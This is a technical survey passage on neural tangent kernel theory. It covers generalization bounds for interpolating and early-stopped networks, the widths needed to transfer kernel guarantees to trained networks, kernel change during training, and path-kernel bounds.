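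Hou and colleagues state that, for every D, this interpolant converges to any smooth target that vanishes near the boundary. The weight n^(−1/5) seems too small for that. It corresponds to λ = n^(−6/5), for which the degrees of freedom, about λ^(−1/b), are below n only if D < 5. In higher dimensions the kernel's built-in penalty is already larger than this λ, and interpolation stays tempered. A constant weight would be enough for every D.

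The spikes are large in the original norm. At a width of n^(−3/D), they contribute about n^(1+3/D) in total, compared with the minimum of n^(1+1/D). Haas and colleagues obtain a similar effect in wide networks by adding small, rapid oscillations to the activation function.

Spikes are harmless on average, but not when an adversary can choose where to test. If the adversary can move each test input by up to a distance r, and r is large enough that many training inputs lie within reach, it can pick the one with the largest label error. For Gaussian label errors, Hou and colleagues prove that the expected squared error under this attack is at least of order ln(nr^D), for both the ordinary NTK interpolant and the spiked one.

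### Whether a norm-based bound can explain good interpolants

Belkin and colleagues concluded that kernel theory cannot rely on norm-based bounds. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) infers from their work that good predictions probably depend on the specific structure of the kernel.

Peter Bartlett and Philip Long made this view precise in 2021. They considered bounds for minimum-norm linear regression that depend only on the fitted function, the sample size n and the confidence level. Under a mild condition on how the bound varies with n, they proved that every such valid bound stays above a constant in some cases where the true excess error tends to zero. This happens because a very similar fitted function can arise from a distribution with few distinct inputs. Test inputs then often coincide with training inputs, where the function reproduces the errors in the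 labels, and a valid bound has to allow for this.

In the same year, Frederic Koehler and colleagues showed that the norm can explain benign interpolation if the bound also uses the distribution of the inputs. They studied linear regression with Gaussian inputs and bounded the test error only for functions that fit every label. If such a function has norm at most B, its squared test error is at most about B²C/n, where C is the total variance in the directions too weak to learn. Fitting the errors in the labels takes a squared norm of about σ²n/C, so the bound is about σ², the lowest error possible.

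The two results are compatible because Bartlett and Long's bounds are not allowed to depend on C. For the ReLU kernel with biases and n between d and d², C is about 0.17. The capacity bound uses k(x, x) = 0.5 instead, which makes it about three times too large on the scale of squared error. When the best possible error is σ², a bound that loose cannot show that the error is close to σ².

The norm still seems able to explain good interpolants, but not to certify them by itself. The earlier caveat about Gaussian inputs also applies to Koehler and colleagues' constants. In a fixed dimension, no refinement can bring the bound down to σ², because the interpolant's true error is higher than σ².

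### Guarantees that survive noise

One remedy is to stop short of an exact fit. With a ridge penalty λ, the errors add to the squared norm of the fitted function at most about

(σ²/(nλ)) · tr T(T + λ)⁻¹,

which is the variance bound divided by λ. At the best penalty, the variance roughly equals the bias bound λB², so the errors add only about B². Take inputs on the sphere in ten dimensions, a million samples and a target in the RKHS. Ignoring constants, the best penalty is 7 × 10⁻⁴ and the errors add about σ² to the squared norm. Fitting them exactly would add about 4.6 million σ².

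Early stopping has much the same effect. Li and colleagues note in their review that training for a time 1/λ gives the same error rates as a penalty λ, apart from saturation. In the ten-dimensional example this means about 1,400/η steps, with η the step size for the averaged loss. Hou and colleagues prove that a suitably stopped network keeps a bounded expected norm and reaches the optimal rate even under attack. They also computed the exact NTK dynamics on synthetic data in one and five dimensions and on a ten-variable medical dataset, and in every case the error fell and then rose as training continued. Belkin and colleagues found that early stopping helped little or not at all on six real datasets, most of them high-dimensional. Held-out data can be used to check whether it helps in a given case.

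Both methods still need a bound B on the norm of the noise-free target, which the certificates constructed earlier can provide. The label errors average to zero at every input, so they don't affect a population certificate.

Noisy labels alone are not enough to obtain B. Even if σ² is known exactly, subtracting σ² tr K⁻¹ from yᵀK⁻¹y does not recover the target's norm, because the noise term varies by far more than the target contributes. In the example with 10,000 points on the ordinary sphere, Gaussian errors of variance 0.04 contribute about 110,000 to yᵀK⁻¹y, with a standard deviation of at least 1,500, while a simple target such as a single coordinate contributes at most 4.

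## From the kernel to a trained network

A ridge penalty or early stopping keeps a kernel predictor's norm bounded even when the labels are noisy. A finite-width network only approximates a kernel predictor, because its tangent kernel is random at initialisation and changes during training. To extend a kernel guarantee to the network, a proof has to bound the difference between the network's predictions and the kernel predictor's.

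### The transfer argument

We can follow the whole argument for a two-layer ReLU network with a trained first layer, unit-norm inputs and labels between −1 and 1. To keep the formulas short, we let the step size η go to zero, which turns gradient descent into a continuous process, gradient flow. Its time t corresponds to ηt for gradient descent on the averaged loss.

The network should start from the zero function, as the kernel method does. Nitanda and Suzuki's pairing of neurons achieves this and leaves the expected kernel unchanged, because each neuron's output sign cancels in the product of two gradients. In a deep network, pairing the neurons of the last hidden layer is enough.

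The next step is to bound how far the weights move. Each neuron moves at a speed of at most 1/√m times the average absolute training error. This average is at most 1, because the root-mean-square error starts at 1 or less and never rises. So after time t, each neuron has moved at most t/√m.

This limits the change in the kernel. A neuron can switch on or off at an input x only if its initial response wᵣᵀx was within t/√m of zero. The response is a standard Gaussian variable, so the fraction of neurons that can switch at x is at most about 0.8t/√m. The kernel at a pair of inputs changes by at most twice that, or 1.6t/√m. For t = 100 and 10⁸ neurons, this bound is 0.016, which is small compared with the kernel's diagonal entries of 0.5. With 10⁴ neurons it is 1.6, which is too large to be useful.

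Finally, compare the predictions. Suppose the network's kernel always stays within δ of the infinite-width kernel. On the training sample, the two sets of predictions then drift apart at a rate of at most δ in root mean square, and the kernel dynamics can only shrink the gap that already exists. After time t this gap is at most δt. At a new input, the gap on the sample feeds into the prediction with a weight of at most 1/2, so the total gap there is at most

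δt + δt²/4.

Since the kernel's change itself grows with time, adding up the contributions gives about (0.8t² + 0.13t³)/√m.

In the earlier example, with ten dimensions, s = 1/2 and a million samples, the best stopping time was about 1,400 and the squared error was about 7 × 10⁻⁴. Keeping the squared gap below that error requires about 2 × 10²⁰ neurons.

A small certificate lowers this number. If yᵀK⁻¹y ≤ B², the root-mean-square training error at time t is at most 0.43B/√t, so the weights slow down as training proceeds. As long as the network's training error follows the kernel's, the gap is about 0.15B²t²/√m. For B = 3 and t = 1,400, this gap is about 140 times smaller than before, and the required width falls by a factor of about 20,000.

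### Closeness away from the training points

In the last step, δ must cover every pair of inputs, because controlling the network on the training sample alone is not enough. In the earlier circle example, cos 3θ and cos 48θ agree at all 51 training points, but their mean squared difference over the whole circle is 1.

A bound that holds with high probability at each new input separately isn't enough either. If it fails with probability p at each input, then on average it fails on a fraction p of the inputs, and which ones depends on the initial weights. A gap of size M on those inputs can add as much as pM² to the mean-square error. Nitanda and Suzuki therefore bound the largest gap over all inputs in the support of the distribution.

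The proof uses induction over the steps of stochastic gradient descent, run on the network and on its finite-width kernel with the same examples. If the output has been bounded at every input so far, each gradient is bounded, and each parameter has moved by at most a constant over √m. This bounds the output at the next step. Because the activation has a bounded second derivative, the network also differs from its linear approximation by at most a constant over √m, simultaneously for all inputs.

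Finally, the proof compares the linear approximation with the kernel method. The kernel never exceeds 12, so each step multiplies the largest gap between them by at most 1 + 12η and adds an error of order η/√m. With a step size near the allowed maximum of 1/24, this factor is about 1.5 per step, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ after 100 steps. The exponential width comes partly from this growth and partly from the induction, in which the bound on the output grows by a factor of at least 112(t + 1) at step t + 1. Read literally, the construction therefore requires a width that grows even faster than exponentially.

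The factor of 1.5 seems avoidable. An existing gap cannot grow in such a step if it is measured in the RKHS norm instead of by its largest value, because the step size times the kernel's largest value is at most 1/2. Nitanda and Suzuki say that reducing the width was not their main aim.

Their proof then passes from the finite-width kernel to the infinite-width one by showing that, once the network is wide enough, the degrees of freedom of the finite kernel are at most three times those of its limit. The argument relies on a two-layer kernel being an average of independent terms, one per neuron. In a deep network, the gradient for one weight depends on the weights in the other layers, so the terms are not independent.

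### Four errors in a deep ReLU network

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* avoids this obstacle by comparing the predictions of the two kernel methods directly. The network has L hidden layers of width m and a fixed output layer. Gradient descent trains all hidden layers on the averaged squared loss. The proof splits the squared error into four parts, shown here without constants or logarithms.

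| Gap between | Bound on its mean square |
|---|---|
| The trained network and its linear approximation at the initial weights | L^(14/3)(ηt)^(4/3)/m^(1/3) |
| That approximation and gradient descent with the finite-width kernel | L^(14/3)(ηt)^(7/3)/m^(1/3) |
| Gradient descent with the finite-width kernel and with the infinite-width kernel | L(ηt)⁴/m^(1/3) |
| Gradient descent with the infinite-width kernel and the target | (ηt)^(1/b)/n + (ηt)^(−2s) |

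The first two rows require control of how signals and gradients pass through the layers. Earlier estimates for the whole input space grew exponentially with depth, while sharper ones covered only the training sample. The new proof extends the sharper estimates to every input on the sphere.

The third row uses the same principle as the bound δt + δt²/4 above: two kernels that differ by at most δ give predictions that differ by a constant times (ηt)²δ. This needs no information about the degrees of freedom of the finite-width kernel. (The bound on δ in the same paper is √(dL)·m^(−1/6), which would add a factor d to this row and d³ to the width it requires.)

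The fourth row contains the familiar variance and squared bias, with 1/(ηt) in place of the penalty λ. With a constant step size, they balance after about n^(b/(2sb+1)) steps, which gives the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors. The result holds whenever 2s + 1/b > 1, which includes many targets outside the RKHS, and it holds without a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of K. A similar theorem covers stochastic gradient descent that draws repeatedly from one sample.

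*Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2024) instead compares the network trained on the sample with the same network trained on the whole distribution, which is used only in the proof. The inputs must be uniform on a sphere, but the target only has to be bounded. In return, the theorem guarantees a small error only once n, d and m are all large enough, and how fast the error shrinks depends on the eigenvalues.

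### Smooth activations and a two-level problem

Smooth activations narrow the gap considerably. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* treats activations that are bounded along with their first two derivatives, such as the sigmoid and tanh. The finite-width kernel then approaches its limit as m^(−1/2), compared with m^(−1/6) in the ReLU proof, and the squared gap between the network and the infinite-width kernel method is at most

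C^L · d(ηt)⁴/m

for some constant C. The power of n in the required width is a third of that in the ReLU result. However, the width now grows exponentially with depth, and so do the error bound and the inverse of the step size.

In stochastic gradient descent, gradient noise adds an error of order η, so the step size η must shrink as n grows. In the ten-dimensional example, stochastic gradient descent takes about two million steps. Full-batch gradient descent takes only about 1,400, but each step uses all one million samples, so it computes about 700 times as many per-sample gradients in total.

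*On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) extends the kernel guarantee to problems with two levels. An outer variable ω determines the labels of an inner regression, and the aim is to choose ω so that the inner solution fits a second set of labels. Such problems arise in causal inference and reinforcement learning. The paper's algorithm reuses the same inner sample at every value of ω it visits, so the trained network has to be accurate for all values of ω at once.

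They prove that early-stopped two-layer ReLU networks with biases achieve this at the optimal rate, up to factors of (ln n)⁴ and the fourth power of the number of coordinates of ω. The width is polynomial in n. The guarantee is for the expected error, which a rare but very bad run could dominate, so the proof replaces the network with zero on a few unlikely events, such as when the least eigenvalue of K is unusually small. The proof therefore still depends on that eigenvalue, but it affects only the width, not the rate.

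A synthetic test with two-dimensional inputs used targets with s just below 0.35, 0.42 and 0.48, all slightly outside the RKHS. As either sample size grew from 100 to 25,600, the part of the error that depends on it fell at about the predicted rates, between n^(−0.51) and n^(−0.59).

### The widths compared

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and p is the failure probability.

| Result | Network | Guarantee | Required width |
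|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU | Test loss of order B/√n | Polynomial in n, 1/μ₀ and 1/p |
| Nitanda and Suzuki | Two-layer, smooth | Optimal rate | Exponential in n |
| Buchanan and colleagues | Deep ReLU | Right sign everywhere on two curves | L⁹⁹ |
| *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* | Deep ReLU | Optimal rate | L¹⁴ · max(L⁸d³n^(7b/(2sb+1)), n^((6s+12)b/(2sb+1))) |
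| *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* | Deep, smooth | Optimal rate | C^L · d · n^((2s+4)b/(2sb+1)) |
| El Khoury and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU | Optimal rate for all ω | Polynomial in n |

Some of the growth with n in the first row is implicit, because μ₀, the lower bound on the least eigenvalue of K, falls as the sample grows. Buchanan and colleagues' theorem needs at least L¹⁰ samples, so the L⁹⁹ in their width equals n^9.9 at the smallest allowed sample size, even though n does not appear explicitly.

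Polynomial widths can still be enormous. In the ten-dimensional example with a million samples, the ReLU result requires about 4 × 10⁵¹ neurons per layer for a network with two hidden layers, and the smooth result requires about 6 × 10¹⁶ times C^L. For two-layer smooth networks trained by gradient descent, *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* lists an earlier result with a width of order d⁵n^0.53, or about 10⁸ in this example. These differences come largely from proof techniques, so they are weak evidence of how wide a network has to be.

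### A target that the fixed kernel learns slowly

Even an infinitely wide network in the kernel regime has the limits of its kernel. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a simple target, a single neuron f*(x) = max(0, ⟨w, x⟩) with an unknown direction w. Earlier work showed that a network with one hidden neuron learns this target from about d log d samples, or about 460 for input dimension d = 100. But the kernel method's test error stays above a positive constant at every sample size polynomial in d.

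The constant depends on the power of d. In high dimensions, a kernel method with between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) samples learns only the part of the target of degree at most ℓ. A ReLU neuron has components of degree 1 and of every even degree. Its Hermite expansion shows that a linear fit misses 27% of its variance, a quadratic fit 3.3% and a quartic fit 1.4%. Going from 3.3% to 1.4% takes about d⁴ samples, or 100 million for d = 100. The kernel method thus needs fairly few samples for a rough approximation but many more for further accuracy.

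A ReLU neuron has a kink along a great circle, or its counterpart in higher dimensions. Functions in the RKHS of the network's tangent kernel need about d/2 derivatives, so for d ≥ 3 the neuron is outside that RKHS. It satisfies the source condition only for s < 3/(2d), which gives a squared-error rate of about n^(−3/(d+2)). At d = 100, halving the squared error takes about 2³⁴ times as much data.

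The one-neuron network has an advantage here because its architecture matches the target exactly. But the comparison also shows a limitation of a fixed kernel, which treats all directions alike and has to learn a high-dimensional function, while the network only has to find one direction.

### How the kernel changes in training

A tiny network shows how a tangent kernel can adapt to the labels. Let f(x) = a⟨w, x⟩, with both a and w trained. Its tangent kernel is

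a²⟨x, x′⟩ + ⟨w, x⟩⟨w, x′⟩.

The second term equals f(x)f(x′)/a². Once the network fits the training labels, this term adds yyᵀ/a² to the kernel matrix, which raises the kernel's weight in the direction of the label vector.

Oymak and colleagues' ResNet20 showed a similar change, but its alignment also rose for corrupted labels, so higher alignment does not by itself mean better predictions. Pretraining made the test error of Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 kernel fall faster as n grew, which is better evidence that predictions improved.

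*Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (Schwab, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) compared trained networks with kernel ridge regression using the networks' own kernels after training. One test used 1,000 samples in ten dimensions and a network of 64 neurons, with a target that depended on a single direction. In every setting, the kernel after training predicted better than the network it came from, and adding the network's output to the kernel predictor did not help. The paper reports that several earlier studies also found that the kernel after training often matches or beats the network. Some of the kernel methods' advantage may come from having a ridge penalty to tune.

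They also trained kernels directly, by changing the weights to minimise the error estimate of Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues, which is computed from K and y. This method never fits the network's own output to the labels. The resulting kernels predicted better still on the synthetic data, and on MNIST and the Higgs dataset with 1,000 training samples and networks 32 to 128 neurons wide.

El Khoury and colleagues also found that a changing kernel helped in their two-level problem. They divided the output by m instead of √m, which lets the weights of a wide network move much more, and varied the size of the initial weights. The inner and outer test losses were both lowest when both networks started from small weights and learned features, and both losses rose as either network approached the kernel regime.

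### Why the final kernel cannot certify itself

The capacity argument behind the old bound requires a class of functions chosen independently of the labels. The kernel after training depends on the labels, so the argument does not justify computing yᵀK⁻¹y with that kernel and putting it into the bound.

Suppose a network has memorised 10,000 random labels ±1, and training has added f(x)f(x′) to its initial ReLU kernel. The kernel matrix changes from K to K + yyᵀ, and its trace rises from 5,000 to 15,000. Under the new kernel, any such labels have a squared norm below 1. With the new matrix in place of K, the leading term of the bound, 2√(yᵀK⁻¹y · tr K)/n, is below 0.025, even though half of the network's predictions on new data will be wrong.

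### A bound along the training path

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, deal with this dependence by following the kernel throughout training. Their *loss path kernel* compares two labelled examples z and z′ through the gradients of their losses ℓ, added up over the path of the weights:

k_path(z, z′) = ∫ ⟨∇ℓ(W(τ), z), ∇ℓ(W(τ), z′)⟩ dτ, for τ from 0 to t.

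Under gradient flow, the loss on any example z after training equals its initial loss minus the average of k_path(z, zᵢ) over the training examples. The final loss is therefore a kernel function, even if the weights move far from their initial values.

A capacity argument requires showing that different samples lead to similar path kernels. Suppose each example's loss has a gradient of length at most G, and this gradient changes at a rate of at most H as the weights move. Replacing one training example then changes the final weights by at most 2Gt/n if the training loss is convex, and by at most 2G(e^(Ht) − 1)/(Hn) otherwise. The possible path kernels therefore form a much smaller class than all the kernels the network could produce.

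For a loss between 0 and 1, the main term of the resulting bound on the gap between test and training loss is

Γ = (2/n) · √(initial training loss − final training loss) · √(Σᵢ ∫ ‖∇ℓ(W(τ), zᵢ)‖² dτ).

It is at most 2G√(t/n). When training reduces the loss quickly, the gradients shrink and Γ stops growing. The theorem adds a term of order √(ln(n/p)/n) and a remainder that, for a non-convex loss, is at most of order √(t/n).

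In the kernel regime, Γ reduces to the norm of the labels. For half the squared loss, labels ±1, zero initial output and the ReLU kernel with k(x, x) = 1/2, training to convergence gives

Γ = √(yᵀK⁻¹y/(2n)).

This loss is at least 1/2 whenever the predicted sign is wrong, so Γ contributes 2Γ = √(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n) to the bound on the misclassification rate. This is the leading term in the bound of Arora and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also give a version that uses only the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of K. When training runs to convergence, this version gives at least √2 for labels ±1. A misclassification rate can't exceed 1, so a useful bound again has to use the labels.

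The bound was tested on a two-layer network with 400 neurons, trained by full-batch gradient descent on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs. Γ rose and then levelled off, as the measured gap did, and it grew with the share of random labels. An older bound based on the norms of the weight matrices was 12,557.3 for this network, far larger than Γ.

Γ also tracked the gap for a ResNet-18 trained by stochastic gradient descent on all of CIFAR-10. In this setting the theorem's remainder is of order t/√n, which for 50,000 images reaches 1 at t ≈ 224, even before constants are included. These experiments therefore show that Γ is a good indicator of the gap, but the complete bound may guarantee nothing for long training.

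One theoretical example goes beyond the fixed kernel, using Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on one unknown direction. The target's lowest non-constant Hermite component has degree q. For a network whose neurons share one trainable direction, Γ vanishes once n is much larger than d^(q/2+2). A kernel method needs about d^r samples if the target is a polynomial of degree r. For q = 2 and r = 6, the network's threshold is d³ samples, compared with d⁶ for the kernel method. For a pure quadratic (q = r = 2), the network's threshold is still d³, but the kernel method needs only about d², so this bound shows an advantage only for targets of sufficiently high degree.

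### What a certificate for the initial kernel still tells us

If the initial kernel has a small-norm certificate, kernel regression learns the task from a known number of samples, and so does a wide enough network. For a network whose kernel changes substantially, the theorem gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. A large norm does not mean that a network will fail, since the single neuron has an infinite norm and the right network still learns it easily.

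The certificate describes the start of training, before the kernel has changed much, but at ordinary widths this phase is short. With a million neurons, the estimate from the transfer argument bounds the network's distance from the kernel method by 0.1 until about t = 7.5. For the ReLU kernel in ten dimensions, each linear component has eigenvalue 1/40, so by then training has fitted only 17% of a linear target. The real network may follow the kernel method for longer, but the proof does not guarantee it.

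A small certificate can also help the path bound by limiting the training time needed. In the kernel regime with B = 3, gradient flow brings the mean-square training error below 0.01 by time B²/(2e · 0.01), or about 166, whatever the sample size. Since the training time t does not have to grow with n, both Γ and the remainder shrink as n grows. Outside the kernel regime, one has to measure the training time and the gradients directly.

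To certify a kernel that has changed during training, one can train the network on half of the sample, freeze its kernel, and compute yᵀK⁻¹y on the other half. The frozen kernel does not depend on the second half, so the capacity bound holds for the minimum-norm interpolant of that half. Memorising the first half's labels no longer lowers the norm, because memorisation gives the kernel no information about the second half's labels. The guarantee covers the kernel predictor and not the trained network, but in Schwab and colleagues' experiments such predictors, with a tuned penalty, were often at least as accurate as the networks they came from.
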